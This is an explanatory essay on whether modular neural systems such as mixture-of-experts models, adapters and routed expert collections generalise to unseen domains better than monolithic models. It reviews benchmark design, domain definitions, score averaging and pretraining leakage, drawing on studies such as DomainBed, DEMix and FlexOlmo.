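# Do modular neural systems generalise better to unseen domains than monolithic models?

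## Modules, monolithic models and unseen domains

A modular neural system divides its work among separable modules, each with its own weights and each used for only some inputs or sub-tasks. A monolithic model is one network that learns all its weights from all the training data and uses all of them on every input. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, contrast a set of relatively independent, composable subsystems with "one tightly coupled structure". Developers mostly pretrain, fine-tune and serve each large language model as a single, monolithic unit, as Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO*. Researchers were already testing around 1990 whether modular systems cope better with kinds of data that were missing from their training, and the answer depends a good deal on what "modular" and "missing" mean.

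A modular language system might have three experts, which are modules specialised to one domain, task or kind of input. One is trained on medical papers, one on court opinions and one on news articles. A router, also called a gate, computes which experts will process a piece of text and with what weight. If a user enters a poem, the usual router turns its scores into weights that sum to one, so it sends the poem to the three experts in some proportion even if none of them suits it. Some designers add a general-purpose module to fall back on, or an unknown-domain bucket for inputs that fit none of the named domains. A monolithic model trained on the same three collections has no router and processes the poem with the same weights as any other text. How well it does depends on how much of what it learned from medicine, law and news carries over to poetry.

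In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) distinguish fixed routing from learned routing. In fixed routing, developers decide in advance which modules handle which inputs, using labels such as the language of a text. In learned routing, the router's weights are learned in training. Hard routing runs only some of the modules, while soft routing runs all of them and weights their outputs.

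"Domain" has no precise definition, according to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed more than 400 papers. Researchers use the term for collections of text that differ in topic or style, such as fiction, telephone calls, biomedical papers and African-American English. In practice, a domain is any group of data that a dataset's builder labelled as one because it shares a source, style, place, language or subject. *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), for example, defined domains by the source of each document. An unseen domain is one with no data in the training stage under study. If developers fine-tune three experts on top of a general language model without using any poetry, poetry is unseen at that stage, even though the base model's own training text probably included thousands of poems.

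### Four kinds of modularity

The simplest way to build the three-expert system is to train each expert on its own domain's data and join them afterwards. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) froze a language model trained on public web text and trained one added block of weights beside it for each separate dataset. Each expert has a vector that the system multiplies with the representation of an incoming token (a word or piece of a word) to get a matching score. An expert processes the token only if its score, after a deduction, is higher than the public module's; otherwise the public module processes it. A poem that resembles none of the special datasets should therefore go mostly to the public module, which is a sensible place for it. The weakness is that each expert trains alongside the public module but never alongside another expert, so training doesn't determine whether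 a borderline passage belongs with the legal expert or the news expert.

Adapters apply the same idea with less compute. An adapter is a small set of added weights that specialises a frozen base model, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the most common kind. Because adapters are small, people share them freely. *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) catalogues several dozen methods for collecting other people's fine-tuned experts and routing among them. The router may choose once per token, once per query or once for a whole task, and it may pick a single expert, mix the outputs of several or average their weights before running anything. The survey calls a task out-of-distribution when the collection has no corresponding expert, as is the case for the poem. Such a system is only partly modular, though, because the frozen base does most of the computing for every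 input. Good performance on a poem may well come from the base rather than the adapters.

A mixture-of-experts layer puts the modules inside one network and trains them together. At each such layer, the router gives every token a probability for each expert, keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities. Wang and colleagues built a model with 128 experts per layer, 8 of which process each token. No one assigns the experts their specialisms. Wang and colleagues found that in a standard model of this type, the experts specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. There may therefore be no legal expert, and the same experts process commas in poems and in contracts. Over a whole text, the tokens use most or all of the experts, so one still has to load the entire model to use it.

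The last kind divides the work by the parts of a task instead of by subject. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of generating dialogue in Swahili by combining a dialogue module with a Swahili module. In robotics, other researchers have paired a module for a particular robot with a module for a particular job. For a system like this, the subject of the poem hardly matters. To summarise the poem in Swahili, it needs a summarising module and a Swahili module, and the two have to work together even if no training example used both.

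### The case for modules

The oldest argument for modularity is that when one network learns several sub-tasks, the weight changes that help with one can undo what it learned for another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed training many separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the cases. The same year, Nowlan and Hinton tested the design in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, using recordings of 75 people saying ten vowels, with two resonant frequencies of the voice as input. They trained on 65 speakers, tested on the other 10, and repeated this with twenty different test groups. The single network misclassified 23.3% of the vowels from new speakers, and the experts with a gate 15.1%. When the gate also received the speaker's category (man, woman or child) and frequency range, the figures were 16.1%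 and 6.2%.

This gap is impressive for a then-new design, but it is less clearly a result about generalisation than it looks. In separate runs on all 75 speakers, again with only the two frequencies as input, the single network got 21.8% of its training data wrong and the modular system 13.9%. The modular system therefore had nearly as large a lead on speakers it had trained on as on new ones. Its experts fitted the task better, and that advantage carried over to new people saying the same ten vowels.

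Interference persists at scale. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe how models that cover very many languages perform worse because the training signals from different languages conflict. Interference can also arise when developers extend a finished model. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) added a light router and separately trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a model of 7 billion parameters. The combined system scored an average of 49.1 across seven benchmark categories, compared with 45.3 when the original model was trained further on the new domains and 47.8 when a monolithic model was retrained on them together. Only a fuller monolithic retraining, which also repeated an earlier stage of training on large domain collections, did better, at 50.5. The experts interfered very little with each other. The mathematics score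 was 57.9 with only the mathematics expert added and 56.2 with all four.

Those experts were all trained on data from the domains they were tested on, so the experiment is evidence about interference, not about unseen domains. The closest thing to a domain without an expert was ordinary chat, where the original model scored 48.9, the fuller retraining 43.2 and the combined system 38.7. I would not conclude much from one category, but it suggests that protecting the domains that have experts does not necessarily protect the others.

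The second attraction is reuse. Developers can replace or upgrade one expert without touching the others, whereas they must retrain a monolithic model as a whole. The third is recombination, which bears most directly on unseen data. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a language with no annotated data for dependency parsing (working out which words in a sentence depend on which). A system can learn a Guaraní module from plain Guaraní text and a parsing module from other languages, then combine the two to parse Guaraní.

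### The case against

Splitting a model into experts also splits its training data. If three experts divide 90 billion words equally, each trains on 30 billion, and an expert for a rare domain is weak because it has even less data. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming enough data for every domain, which is reasonable for news but less so for Guaraní poetry.

Separate experts also cannot learn from each other. Medical papers, court judgments and news reports share most of their grammar and much of their vocabulary, and a monolithic model would apply those shared features to the poem. In Rich Caruana's early work on multitask learning, as recounted in *One Network Fits All?* (Agarwala, Das and colleagues, 2021), training on several tasks together could generalise much better than training on them separately, although unrelated tasks seemed to hurt. Agarwala and colleagues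 proved that a two-layer network with ordinary training can learn many unrelated tasks at once if the inputs for each task form a well-separated cluster. The data required grows with the sum of what the tasks need individually, times a factor polynomial in the number of tasks. When a decision tree of depth h over d attributes determines the task, the requirement is larger, growing roughly as d to the power h. Interference between tasks is therefore not a fundamental barrier, at least for the simple tasks in the proof. The theorem leaves the question of unseen domains open, because every task it covers appears in training.

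Most modular systems now compromise by sharing some weights between modules. Shi and colleagues, for example, froze the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and gave every expert the same ones. The disagreement is often about how many weights to share.

Modular systems can fail in a way monolithic models cannot, by sending an input to the wrong module. Pfeiffer and colleagues list three problems with learned routing: training is unstable at the start because the router has no basis for choosing between untrained modules, the router may end up using only a few modules, and it may fit noise in the training data. They link the last problem to a finding by Mikel Artetxe and others that mixture-of-experts models which route token by token lost performance on text from outside their training domains. In experiments on synthetic data, learned routers have also done worse than fixed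 ones, by a margin that grew with the number of tasks, though at least one study of instruction following in simulated environments found the reverse.

Fixed routing also requires somebody to choose the domains, which is difficult. Amer and Maul note that people seldom understand a problem well enough to divide it into meaningful parts, and that modules bring extra settings to tune and conflicting outputs to reconcile. Wang and colleagues add that fixed domains make a model hard to apply to new ones, such as the poem when the chosen domains are medical, legal and news.

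### Three kinds of novelty

Much of the disagreement over modules comes from treating all unseen data alike. The mildest case is a new blend of known domains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, define a blend as a weighted mixture

p = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₖpₖ,

where each pᵢ is the distribution of one training domain and the weights λᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. An inbox with 70% court opinions, 20% medical papers and 10% news is a blend in this sense. A single judgment on medical malpractice is one only loosely, because its sentences need not look like sentences from either source. For a fixed model, blends hold no nasty surprises. Its average error on a blend is the weighted average of its errors on the components, so if it gets 10% of medical items wrong, 20% of news items and 30%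 of legal ones, no blend can push it above 30%. Modules can improve on that by giving the right expert more weight.

An unseen domain can also be a new combination of known parts. Handling it takes what Hupkes and colleagues call compositional generalisation, the ability to recombine elements learned earlier to handle new inputs made from them. Parsing Guaraní is an example. No reweighting of whole domains would produce it, since none of the training sets contains parsed Guaraní, but together they contain every part needed. Modules can have a large advantage on toy problems of this kind. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), three networks learned a bell-shaped surface over two inputs that can be written as a product of two single-variable curves. Only the network with separate channels built in generalised to a region without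 training examples, while a fully connected network and one with a narrow middle layer both showed sizeable gaps there. However, the task suited the modular architecture, and the parts of a real problem are not identified in advance.

The third possibility is that the input is neither a blend nor a recombination. A poem whose meaning depends on line breaks and metre may be such an input for a system trained on medicine, law and news. Theory is less helpful here. One way to formalise going beyond the known domains is to let some of the weights λ be slightly negative while they still sum to one. With the error rates above and a minimum weight of −0.1, the worst-case error rises from 30% to 33%. But this still describes the new domain in terms of the old ones, and poetry may not fit that description.

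Rosenfeld and colleagues also compared training methods in a repeated game, in which an opponent keeps presenting new mixtures and the learner updates after each one. They proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee better results than empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary training that minimises average error over the pooled data, or a noisy variant of it. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it does not rule out a modular advantage in practice. Still, anyone who expects modules to win on an unseen domain should be able to name the extra assumption, for example that the domain is a blend the router can recognise, or that the task breaks into parts for which modules exist. The experiments on DomainBed, a benchmark for unseen domains, are consistent with this result.

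### Perplexity and accuracy

Researchers score both designs on a held-out set, data that they keep out of training and use only for testing. Two measures recur.

Perplexity measures a language model's average uncertainty about the next token. It is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually occurred, raised to the power −1/N. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models use the same vocabulary.

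Accuracy is the share of test items, such as vowels to identify or multiple-choice questions, that a system gets right, and higher is better. It does not measure how close wrong answers were, so a system can improve its perplexity on poems without answering more questions about them correctly.

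## How a test on unseen domains is built

To test a model on unseen domains, researchers decide what counts as a domain, set some whole domains aside, train on the others, measure performance on the domains they set aside, and combine the results. The first and last steps largely determine what the final number means.

A test on unseen domains keeps whole domains out of the training data. In an ordinary test, researchers shuffle all their data and hold back a random share, so every source contributes to both training and testing. If the data are photographs from wildlife cameras, the test photographs come from cameras that also supplied training photographs, and a model can score well partly because it has learned which animals visit which clearing. A test on unseen domains instead uses photographs from cameras that supplied none of the training data. Nowlan and Hinton's vowel experiment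 held out people rather than cameras, testing on ten speakers who had no recordings in the training data.

The training and test domains also need to contain different underlying items. In Rotated MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each domain contains digits rotated by a particular angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so a test digit has already appeared in training at a different angle. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) gave each angle its own digits because they regard reusing them as leaking test data.

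### Choosing the domains

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), defines a domain label as an indication of which distribution a data point came from, such as the name of a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues used a document's source as the label because it is easy to record and roughly tracks the social process that produced the text. *Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) also labels by source but lists other things that make language vary, including vocabulary, the writer's demographic group or community, the purpose of the text and when it was written. Labelling by any of these would group the same documents differently, so a text could belong to an unseen domain under one labelling and a familiar domain under another.

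Image researchers often define domains by visual style. The PACS dataset, for instance, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Other image datasets define domains by camera location or background. Hospitals are natural domains in medicine, since systems trained on one hospital's data often do worse at others.

Languages have clearer boundaries than most domains. A new task differs from a new domain because it changes the answers as well as the inputs. For example, a model that has learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4 faces a new task when it has to recognise 5 to 9, even though the images come from the same source. Mucsányi and colleagues consider a change of task generally much harder than a change of domain.

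Researchers also have to decide how much developers may know about the test domain. Mucsányi and colleagues use "domain generalisation" only for tests in which developers have labelled data from several domains and no data from the test domain. If developers have even unlabelled samples from the test domain, the setting is domain adaptation, and the scores are not comparable. Some of Gururangan and colleagues' results count as adaptation under this definition, because their system first processes 100 passages from the new domain to estimate which experts suit it.

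### Eight sources for training, eight for testing

Gururangan and colleagues used one fixed split, training models on eight sources with 73.8 billion words in total. The largest source was Reddit comments, at 25 billion words, and the smallest was newswire sentences, at 0.7 billion. The others were news articles, US court opinions, medical papers, web pages, computer science papers and Amazon product reviews. They tested the same models on eight further sources, using 1 or 10 million words from each. The table pairs each test source with the training source most like it in subject or genre.

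| Held-out source | Most similar training source |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 research papers | Medical papers |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | Amazon product reviews |
| Computational linguistics papers | Computer science papers |
| Recent articles from 400 news sites | News articles and newswire |
| Commercial contracts | US court opinions |
| Tweets | Reddit comments |
| Out-of-copyright books | No specific one |
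| GitHub code | No specific one |

All eight sources are unseen in that the models trained on no data from them, but few cover new subjects. A low perplexity on COVID-19 papers is evidence that a system can handle medical papers from a new collection about a new disease. The code is a much better test of how a system handles unfamiliar material, and an average over all eight sources mixes these two kinds of evidence.

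Li and colleagues ran their main comparisons on the same corpus, then extended it to 80 sources and 192 billion words to study larger collections of experts. They trained on 64 sources and tested on 16. Five of the original held-out sources moved into training: the COVID-19 papers, Yelp reviews, tweets, old books and computational linguistics papers. They also divided the code by programming language, training on Python, Java, JavaScript and several others and holding out SQL, Rust, Perl, TeX and Fortran. Of the original held-out sources, only the contracts and the recent news articles stayed entirely held out. COVID-19 papers therefore count as unseen in one set of results but not in another, even though much the same people ran the experiments.

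The new test sources vary just as much in how far they differ from the training data. IMDB film reviews are held out, but the training data include Amazon's film and television reviews. Tweets about COVID-19 are close to a recombination of training sources, since ordinary tweets and COVID-19 papers both appear in training, though never together. Speeches from the Irish parliament, emails from the energy company Enron and essays by people taking an English exam have no such obvious counterparts in the training data.

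### Leaving out one domain at a time

With a fixed split, the result depends on which domains the researchers happened to hold out. The alternative is to hold out each domain in turn. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this in DomainBed, a set of programs and, initially, seven datasets for comparing training methods on unseen image domains.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | Domains | Images | Classes |
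|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How colour relates to the label | 3 | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 6 | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | Visual style | 4 | 9,991 | 7 |
| VLCS | Photo collection of origin | 4 | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | Visual style | 4 | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 4 | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Visual style | 6 | 586,575 | 345 |

For PACS, researchers train a model on three of the four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and test it on the fourth. They repeat this with a new training run for each held-out domain, which gives four scores. With empirical risk minimisation (ERM), accuracy was 97.8% on unseen photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 77.9% on cartoons, with a mean of 85.7%.

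Each of those runs involves a small search over settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz split every domain into 80% for training or final testing and 20% for choosing settings such as the learning rate. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices to report a standard error. Testing nine methods required training 45,900 networks. Choosing among the 20 combinations without using the test domain is itself difficult.

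Leaving out each domain in turn would take a lot of computing for language models. Gururangan and colleagues trained each of theirs for about 48 hours on between 32 and 128 graphics processors, and with eight sources they would have needed eight such runs for every design and size. A fixed split needs only one. Because a single model then produces all the scores, differences between them come from the test domains and not from differences in training. A leave-one-out mean combines scores from several models. The 85.7% for PACS, for example, is the average score of four networks, each trained on different data.

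In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object that the usual procedure lets researchers pick different settings for each test domain, although the goal is one model that copes with many unfamiliar domains. They recommend testing each trained model on several held-out domains at once, much as language researchers already do.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question whether some of the datasets are realistic. Somebody who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few, and it is not obvious that a network trained only on photographs should be able to recognise cartoons. They suggest better tests, such as medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities.

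Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the *WILDS* benchmark from practical shifts of this kind. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, it contains several tasks, each with its own domains. In some tasks, the test domain is entirely new. Others involve subpopulation shift, where every test group appears somewhere in the training data and a system has to do well even on the group it handles worst. A subpopulation test is therefore an extreme case of a blend, with all the weight on one known group. *WILDS* covers many more domains and tasks than the DEMix corpus, which Gururangan and colleagues built because they needed a large amount of text with source labels for training language models.

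Benchmark domains don't stay unseen for long, because researchers use information about them whenever they adjust their methods in response to test results. Mucsányi and colleagues call benchmarking on unseen domains contradictory for this reason, but accept that the field has no other way to monitor progress.

### Measuring how new a domain is

Some held-out domains are much closer to the training data than others, so it would help to measure the distance. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz summarise it, a theoretical result by Shai Ben-David and others shows that a classifier's error on a test domain is at most its error on the training domain plus a measure of how much the two domains differ.

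For text, the simplest approach is to count shared words or phrases. Gururangan and colleagues used bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words. They ran each of their eight experts on each of the eight training sources and compared the results with the bigram overlap between that source and the expert's own. Experts did better on sources with more overlap, but the relationship was fairly loose, with a correlation of 0.40, which accounts for about 16% of the variation. The correlation may also be an overestimate, since the reported statistics imply that the calculation covered all 64 pairs, including the eight in which an expert processed its own domain.

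For images, a common measure is the Fréchet Inception distance. A pretrained network called Inception turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. For each of the two sets of images, one then computes the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, of how the features vary together. The distance is

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average image differs between the sets, and the second when the kind of variation differs. Two sets with identical averages and identical variation have a distance of zero.

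Yu and colleagues calculated the distance between test domains and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs often used for pretraining. In Office-Home, it was 57 for real-world photographs, 62 for art, 78 for product images and 92 for clip art. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each of these domains, using a network pretrained on ImageNet, the ERM accuracies were 77.3%, 62.7%, 76.5% and 53.4%, respectively. The closest domain was the easiest and the most distant was the hardest, but product images were much easier than art despite being further away. Product images have no background, which may make the objects easier to recognise. In PACS, sketches are further from ImageNet than cartoons are (210 against 149), yet the network did about equally well on both. The distance is only a rough guide to difficulty. It also depends on which data it is measured from, because a domain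 can be far from the training domains but close to the pretraining data.

The most direct measure is to train the system with and without a domain and compare the results. Gururangan and colleagues did this with their smallest model, replacing each source in turn with old books. Training without court opinions raised perplexity on them from 8.9 to 22.7. Training without web pages raised perplexity on them only from 20.9 to 25.4, presumably because the other sources contain much similar text. More surprisingly, perplexity on newswire sentences rose from 13.7 to 30.4, although the training data still included 15 billion words of news articles. Text from a new source can evidently be hard to predict even when the subject is familiar, so the COVID-19 papers and Yelp reviews may be harder tests than their subjects suggest. The drawback is that every domain needs an extra training run.

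### A bucket for everything else

A modular system that will receive unfamiliar inputs often needs an unknown-domain bucket for them. The three common ways to make one produce quite different buckets.

One method is to collect the documents that an existing labelling scheme left unlabelled. Li and colleagues sorted academic papers by subject and made a training domain out of those that the catalogue had marked "N/A". It contains 1.3% of the words in the 80-source corpus, more than psychology or chemistry. But an expert trained on this domain does not specialise in unfamiliar subjects. The papers may well be ordinary physics or history papers that nobody labelled, so there is no particular reason to expect a paper on a new subject to resemble them.

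Another approach is to train the router to recognise an "other" class. In *MoDEM*, Simonds, Kurniawan and Lau (2024) built a system that sends each question to one of several complete language models. The router, a separate network with 304 million parameters, sorts questions into maths, health, science, coding and other. Simonds and colleagues trained it on public datasets for each class, plus about 10,000 conversational questions per class that a large language model generated from 100 handwritten examples. "Other" had the most training data, with 700,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for health.

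The router classified 97% of test questions correctly when they came from the datasets used in training. Simonds and colleagues then tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which they had kept out of the router's training. They first assigned each subject to one of the five classes by hand.

| Class | Router accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Maths | 96.63% |
| Science | 83.02% |
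| Health | 81.18% |
| Coding | 77.42% |
| Other | 52.94% |

So when a question belonged with no specialist, the router still sent it to one nearly half the time. The 97% figure didn't reflect this because it was measured on questions from the same datasets as the training questions.

Simonds and colleagues attribute the low score to the class having no concrete definition, which makes it hard to find training data that covers it. Maths questions have features in common, so a large enough sample will resemble the next question. "Other" includes everything people might ask about outside four subjects, but any sample of it comes from a few particular collections, and many of those used here were news summaries and Wikipedia text. A router trained on them can learn to recognise those kinds of text, but it has little basis for classifying an exam question on moral philosophy as "other". Adding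 more of the same data would not fix this. The training labels were also somewhat inconsistent, since a collection called P3 supplied examples for both "science" and "other".

The effect on the whole system was small. The larger version of MoDEM scored 87.7% on MMLU, compared with 86.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, the general-purpose model that handled "other" questions. Misdirected questions probably did little harm because the science and coding "experts" were both Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model that can also answer history questions well. The same router would reduce accuracy more in a system with narrower experts.

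The third way, a confidence threshold, requires no examples of unknown inputs. Suppose a router computes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 for medicine, law and news. If the threshold is 0.5, no domain reaches it and the input goes to the bucket. FlexOlmo similarly subtracts from each expert's score, so a token goes to the public module unless an expert outscores that module by some margin.

Thresholds also have problems. Models tend to be confident on data unlike anything they have seen, as Mucsányi and colleagues note, so a classifier might give a poem a 0.9 probability of being news. Low confidence is also ambiguous. A court judgment on medical malpractice could get equal probabilities for medicine and law because both experts are relevant, and a system that sent it to the bucket would discard the two modules it most needed. Finally, setting the threshold well requires a sample of unfamiliar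 inputs, which brings back the difficulty with the "other" class.

### Combining the scores

Researchers usually average the test scores across domains, giving each domain equal weight. Yu and colleagues report ERM accuracies on three DomainNet domains: 11.09% on quickdraw (rapid line drawings), 60.75% on real photographs and 47.98% on sketches. The mean is 39.94%, which is not close to the accuracy on any of the three. Even the quickdraw accuracy is far better than guessing, because there are 345 classes to choose from.

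The mean is the model's accuracy on a mix with equal parts of each domain. On a mix of 80% quick drawings, with the rest split equally between the other domains, its accuracy would be 19.7%. On any mix, it would be at least 11.09%, the model's score on its worst domain. For the other three DomainNet domains (clip art, infographics and paintings), the mean is similar, at 41.64%, but the worst score is 19.20%.

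Averaging scores across unseen domains can be misleading. In Colored MNIST, a simple rule based on colour gives the right answer for 80% or 90% of the images in two domains, but for only 10% in the third. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out the third domain, ERM scored 10.0%, much worse than the 50% or so expected from guessing. It scored about 73% when they held out either of the other two. The mean is 52.0%, close to chance, even though ERM had learned something useful in two cases and something harmful in the other.

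Averaging can also hide differences between modular and monolithic models. In Gururangan and colleagues' largest comparison on their training sources, the monolithic model and the modular one (with the right expert chosen by label) both had a mean perplexity of 13.8, but the modular model was better on five sources and worse on web pages, news articles and Reddit. Mean perplexity also gives more weight to domains that are harder to predict. The monolithic model's perplexity was 28.4 on Reddit comments and 6.8 on court opinions, so a 10% improvement on Reddit lowers the mean about four times as much as a 10% improvement on court opinions.

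The choice between mean and worst score can reverse a ranking. These are the accuracies of three non-modular training methods on the four camera locations in Terra Incognita, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. Mixup trains on averages of pairs of images from different domains, and group DRO gives extra weight to training domains with larger errors.

| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
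| Mixup | 60.6 | 41.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 48.9 | 35.2 |
| ERM | 50.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 37.6 | 47.2 | 37.6 |
| Group DRO | 47.2 | 40.1 | 57.6 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 40.1 |

Mixup has the highest mean score and group DRO the lowest, but the order is reversed for scores on the worst location. The standard errors on those worst-location scores are between one and two points, so ERM's middle position is uncertain, but the gap of almost five points between Mixup and group DRO is probably real. Group DRO's advantage did not carry over to DomainNet, where it did worse than ERM both on average and on the hardest domain, quickdraw (8.8% against 12.8%). Giving more weight to the hardest training domains, as group DRO does, therefore doesn't reliably help with the hardest unseen one.

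The choice between the mean and the worst score across test domains depends on the use. The mean suits a developer who expects to meet many new domains, roughly like the tested ones, and can tolerate failing on some of them. The worst score suits a hospital system that has to work at every site. But the worst score comes from a single domain, so it is noisier, and adding another test domain can lower it but not raise it. Comparing worst scores between a benchmark with four domains and one with sixteen is therefore unfair.

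High perplexity on an unseen domain can also mean only that the domain is difficult for every model. When Gururangan and colleagues retrained without each source, perplexity was highest on Reddit, at 51.3, but a model trained with Reddit data still had a perplexity of 34.4, so leaving Reddit out made it only 1.5 times as high. Perplexity on court opinions was among the lowest, at 22.7, but this was 2.6 times the figure with court opinions in training, the largest relative increase of any domain.

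## What can distort the comparison

A modular system can beat a monolithic model on held-out domains for reasons unrelated to modularity. The pretrained weights may already reflect the test domain, researchers may have used test scores to tune one of the systems, or one system may have more parameters, compute or information. Some of these problems change accuracy by only a point or two, but many of the differences between methods are just as small.

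### Leakage from pretraining

Leakage occurs when information about the test domain reaches the system before the test, and pretraining is a common source. Most image networks in these tests start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or web images. The test domain is excluded only from the later training stage, so the pretraining data may include images from it.

Yu and colleagues looked for leakage by adapting ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet's images and labels. In linear probing, they trained only the last layer, so every feature the network used came from pretraining. In full fine-tuning, they updated all the layers on the training domains. On Office-Home, linear probing averaged 67.9% on unseen domains and fine-tuning 65.5%, although with enough data fine-tuning should do better because it learns more from the training domains.

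The network therefore did better on unseen domains when it learned less from the training domains. Its accuracy must have come mostly from ImageNet, which contains many labelled photographs similar to the test images, more than from generalising across the training domains. Results on PACS fit this explanation. On unseen photographs, linear probing did as well as fine-tuning (97.7% against 97.4%), but on sketches, which look much less like ImageNet, it scored 45.9% against fine-tuning's 77.1%.

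Yu and colleagues then switched to weights from MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method that learns from images without their labels. On Office-Home, linear probing now scored 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. They conclude that weights trained without labels leak less. This reversal is weaker evidence than the PACS pattern, because self-supervised features may need more adjustment before a single layer can separate the classes. With SimCLR-v2, another self-supervised method, linear probing scored only 7.5% and fine-tuning 53.8%. MoCo-v2 also learned from ImageNet's images, so using it removes leakage from the labels but not from the images.

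The choice of pretrained weights also changes which methods look best. Yu and colleagues re-ranked ten training methods using MoCo-v2 weights, with two test domains at a time on the two largest datasets. Fishr fell from third to eighth, and RSC rose from seventh to second. Rankings from networks trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.26 with rankings from supervised weights and 0.58 with rankings from MoCo-v2 weights. Training from scratch is the safest remedy, but most of the datasets are too small for it.

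This kind of leakage can favour modular systems. Many of them freeze a pretrained base and add adapters or experts to it, so they keep whatever the base learned about the test domain. A monolithic model that updates all its weights may lose some of this, which makes the modular system appear to generalise better. Starting both systems from the same weights helps, because a better pretrained backbone can be mistaken for a benefit of modules, a problem that also affects GMoE, an image model with mixture-of-experts layers. It also helps to report the score of the untouched base model, because if the base does as well as the modular system, the modules have not improved performance on that domain.

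### Taking a domain out of the training data

Web-scale pretraining makes leakage harder to avoid. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, was trained on hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. Earlier researchers removed near-copies of the test images from this kind of data and found that CLIP still generalised well. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can learn what sketches look like without training on a particular test sketch. The filtered data still included around 11 million "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and clip art.

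To remove the whole domain, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions. They set the classifiers so that about 98% of the accepted images were correctly classified, which meant discarding many usable ones. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining 57 million natural images. They compared it with CLIP models trained on the same number of images from other mixtures, using test sets they had also cleaned.

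| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

More than half of the ordinary model's accuracy on renditions therefore depended on training on them. That share stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so more natural images would probably not have closed the gap. The remaining 17.8% is real generalisation from photographs to drawings. This is the cleanest available measurement of pretraining leakage because the models differ only in their data. However, each model takes several days to train on four or eight graphics processors, and the method only works for domains a classifier can recognise.

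Another option, which takes less compute, is to make an existing model forget a domain. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on general captioned images while also training its image encoder to make DomainNet pictures indistinguishable from random noise. A control that received only the general training had an accuracy of 67.0% on clip art, 57.2% on sketches and 8.2% on quick drawings. The model trained to forget had 53.0% on clip art, 45.5% on sketches and 0.3% on quick drawings, which is no better than guessing.

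These drops probably overstate the leakage. Average accuracy on 33 other datasets that Son and colleagues had not tried to remove also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so the procedure did some general damage. Unlearning also trains the model to treat sketches as noise, which a model that had never trained on sketches would not have learned to do. Unlearning is useful for checking whether a method keeps its advantage when the base model has little information about the test domain, but it gives a poor estimate of how a model never trained on that domain would perform.

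The third option is to split the test set without changing the model. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely CLIP matched each test image to its correct label before any fine-tuning. They divided five DomainBed datasets into well-matched and poorly matched images. ERM scored 71.1% on the well-matched images and 47.0% on the poorly matched ones. CLIPood, a method that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original CLIP, scored 84.7% and 57.1%.

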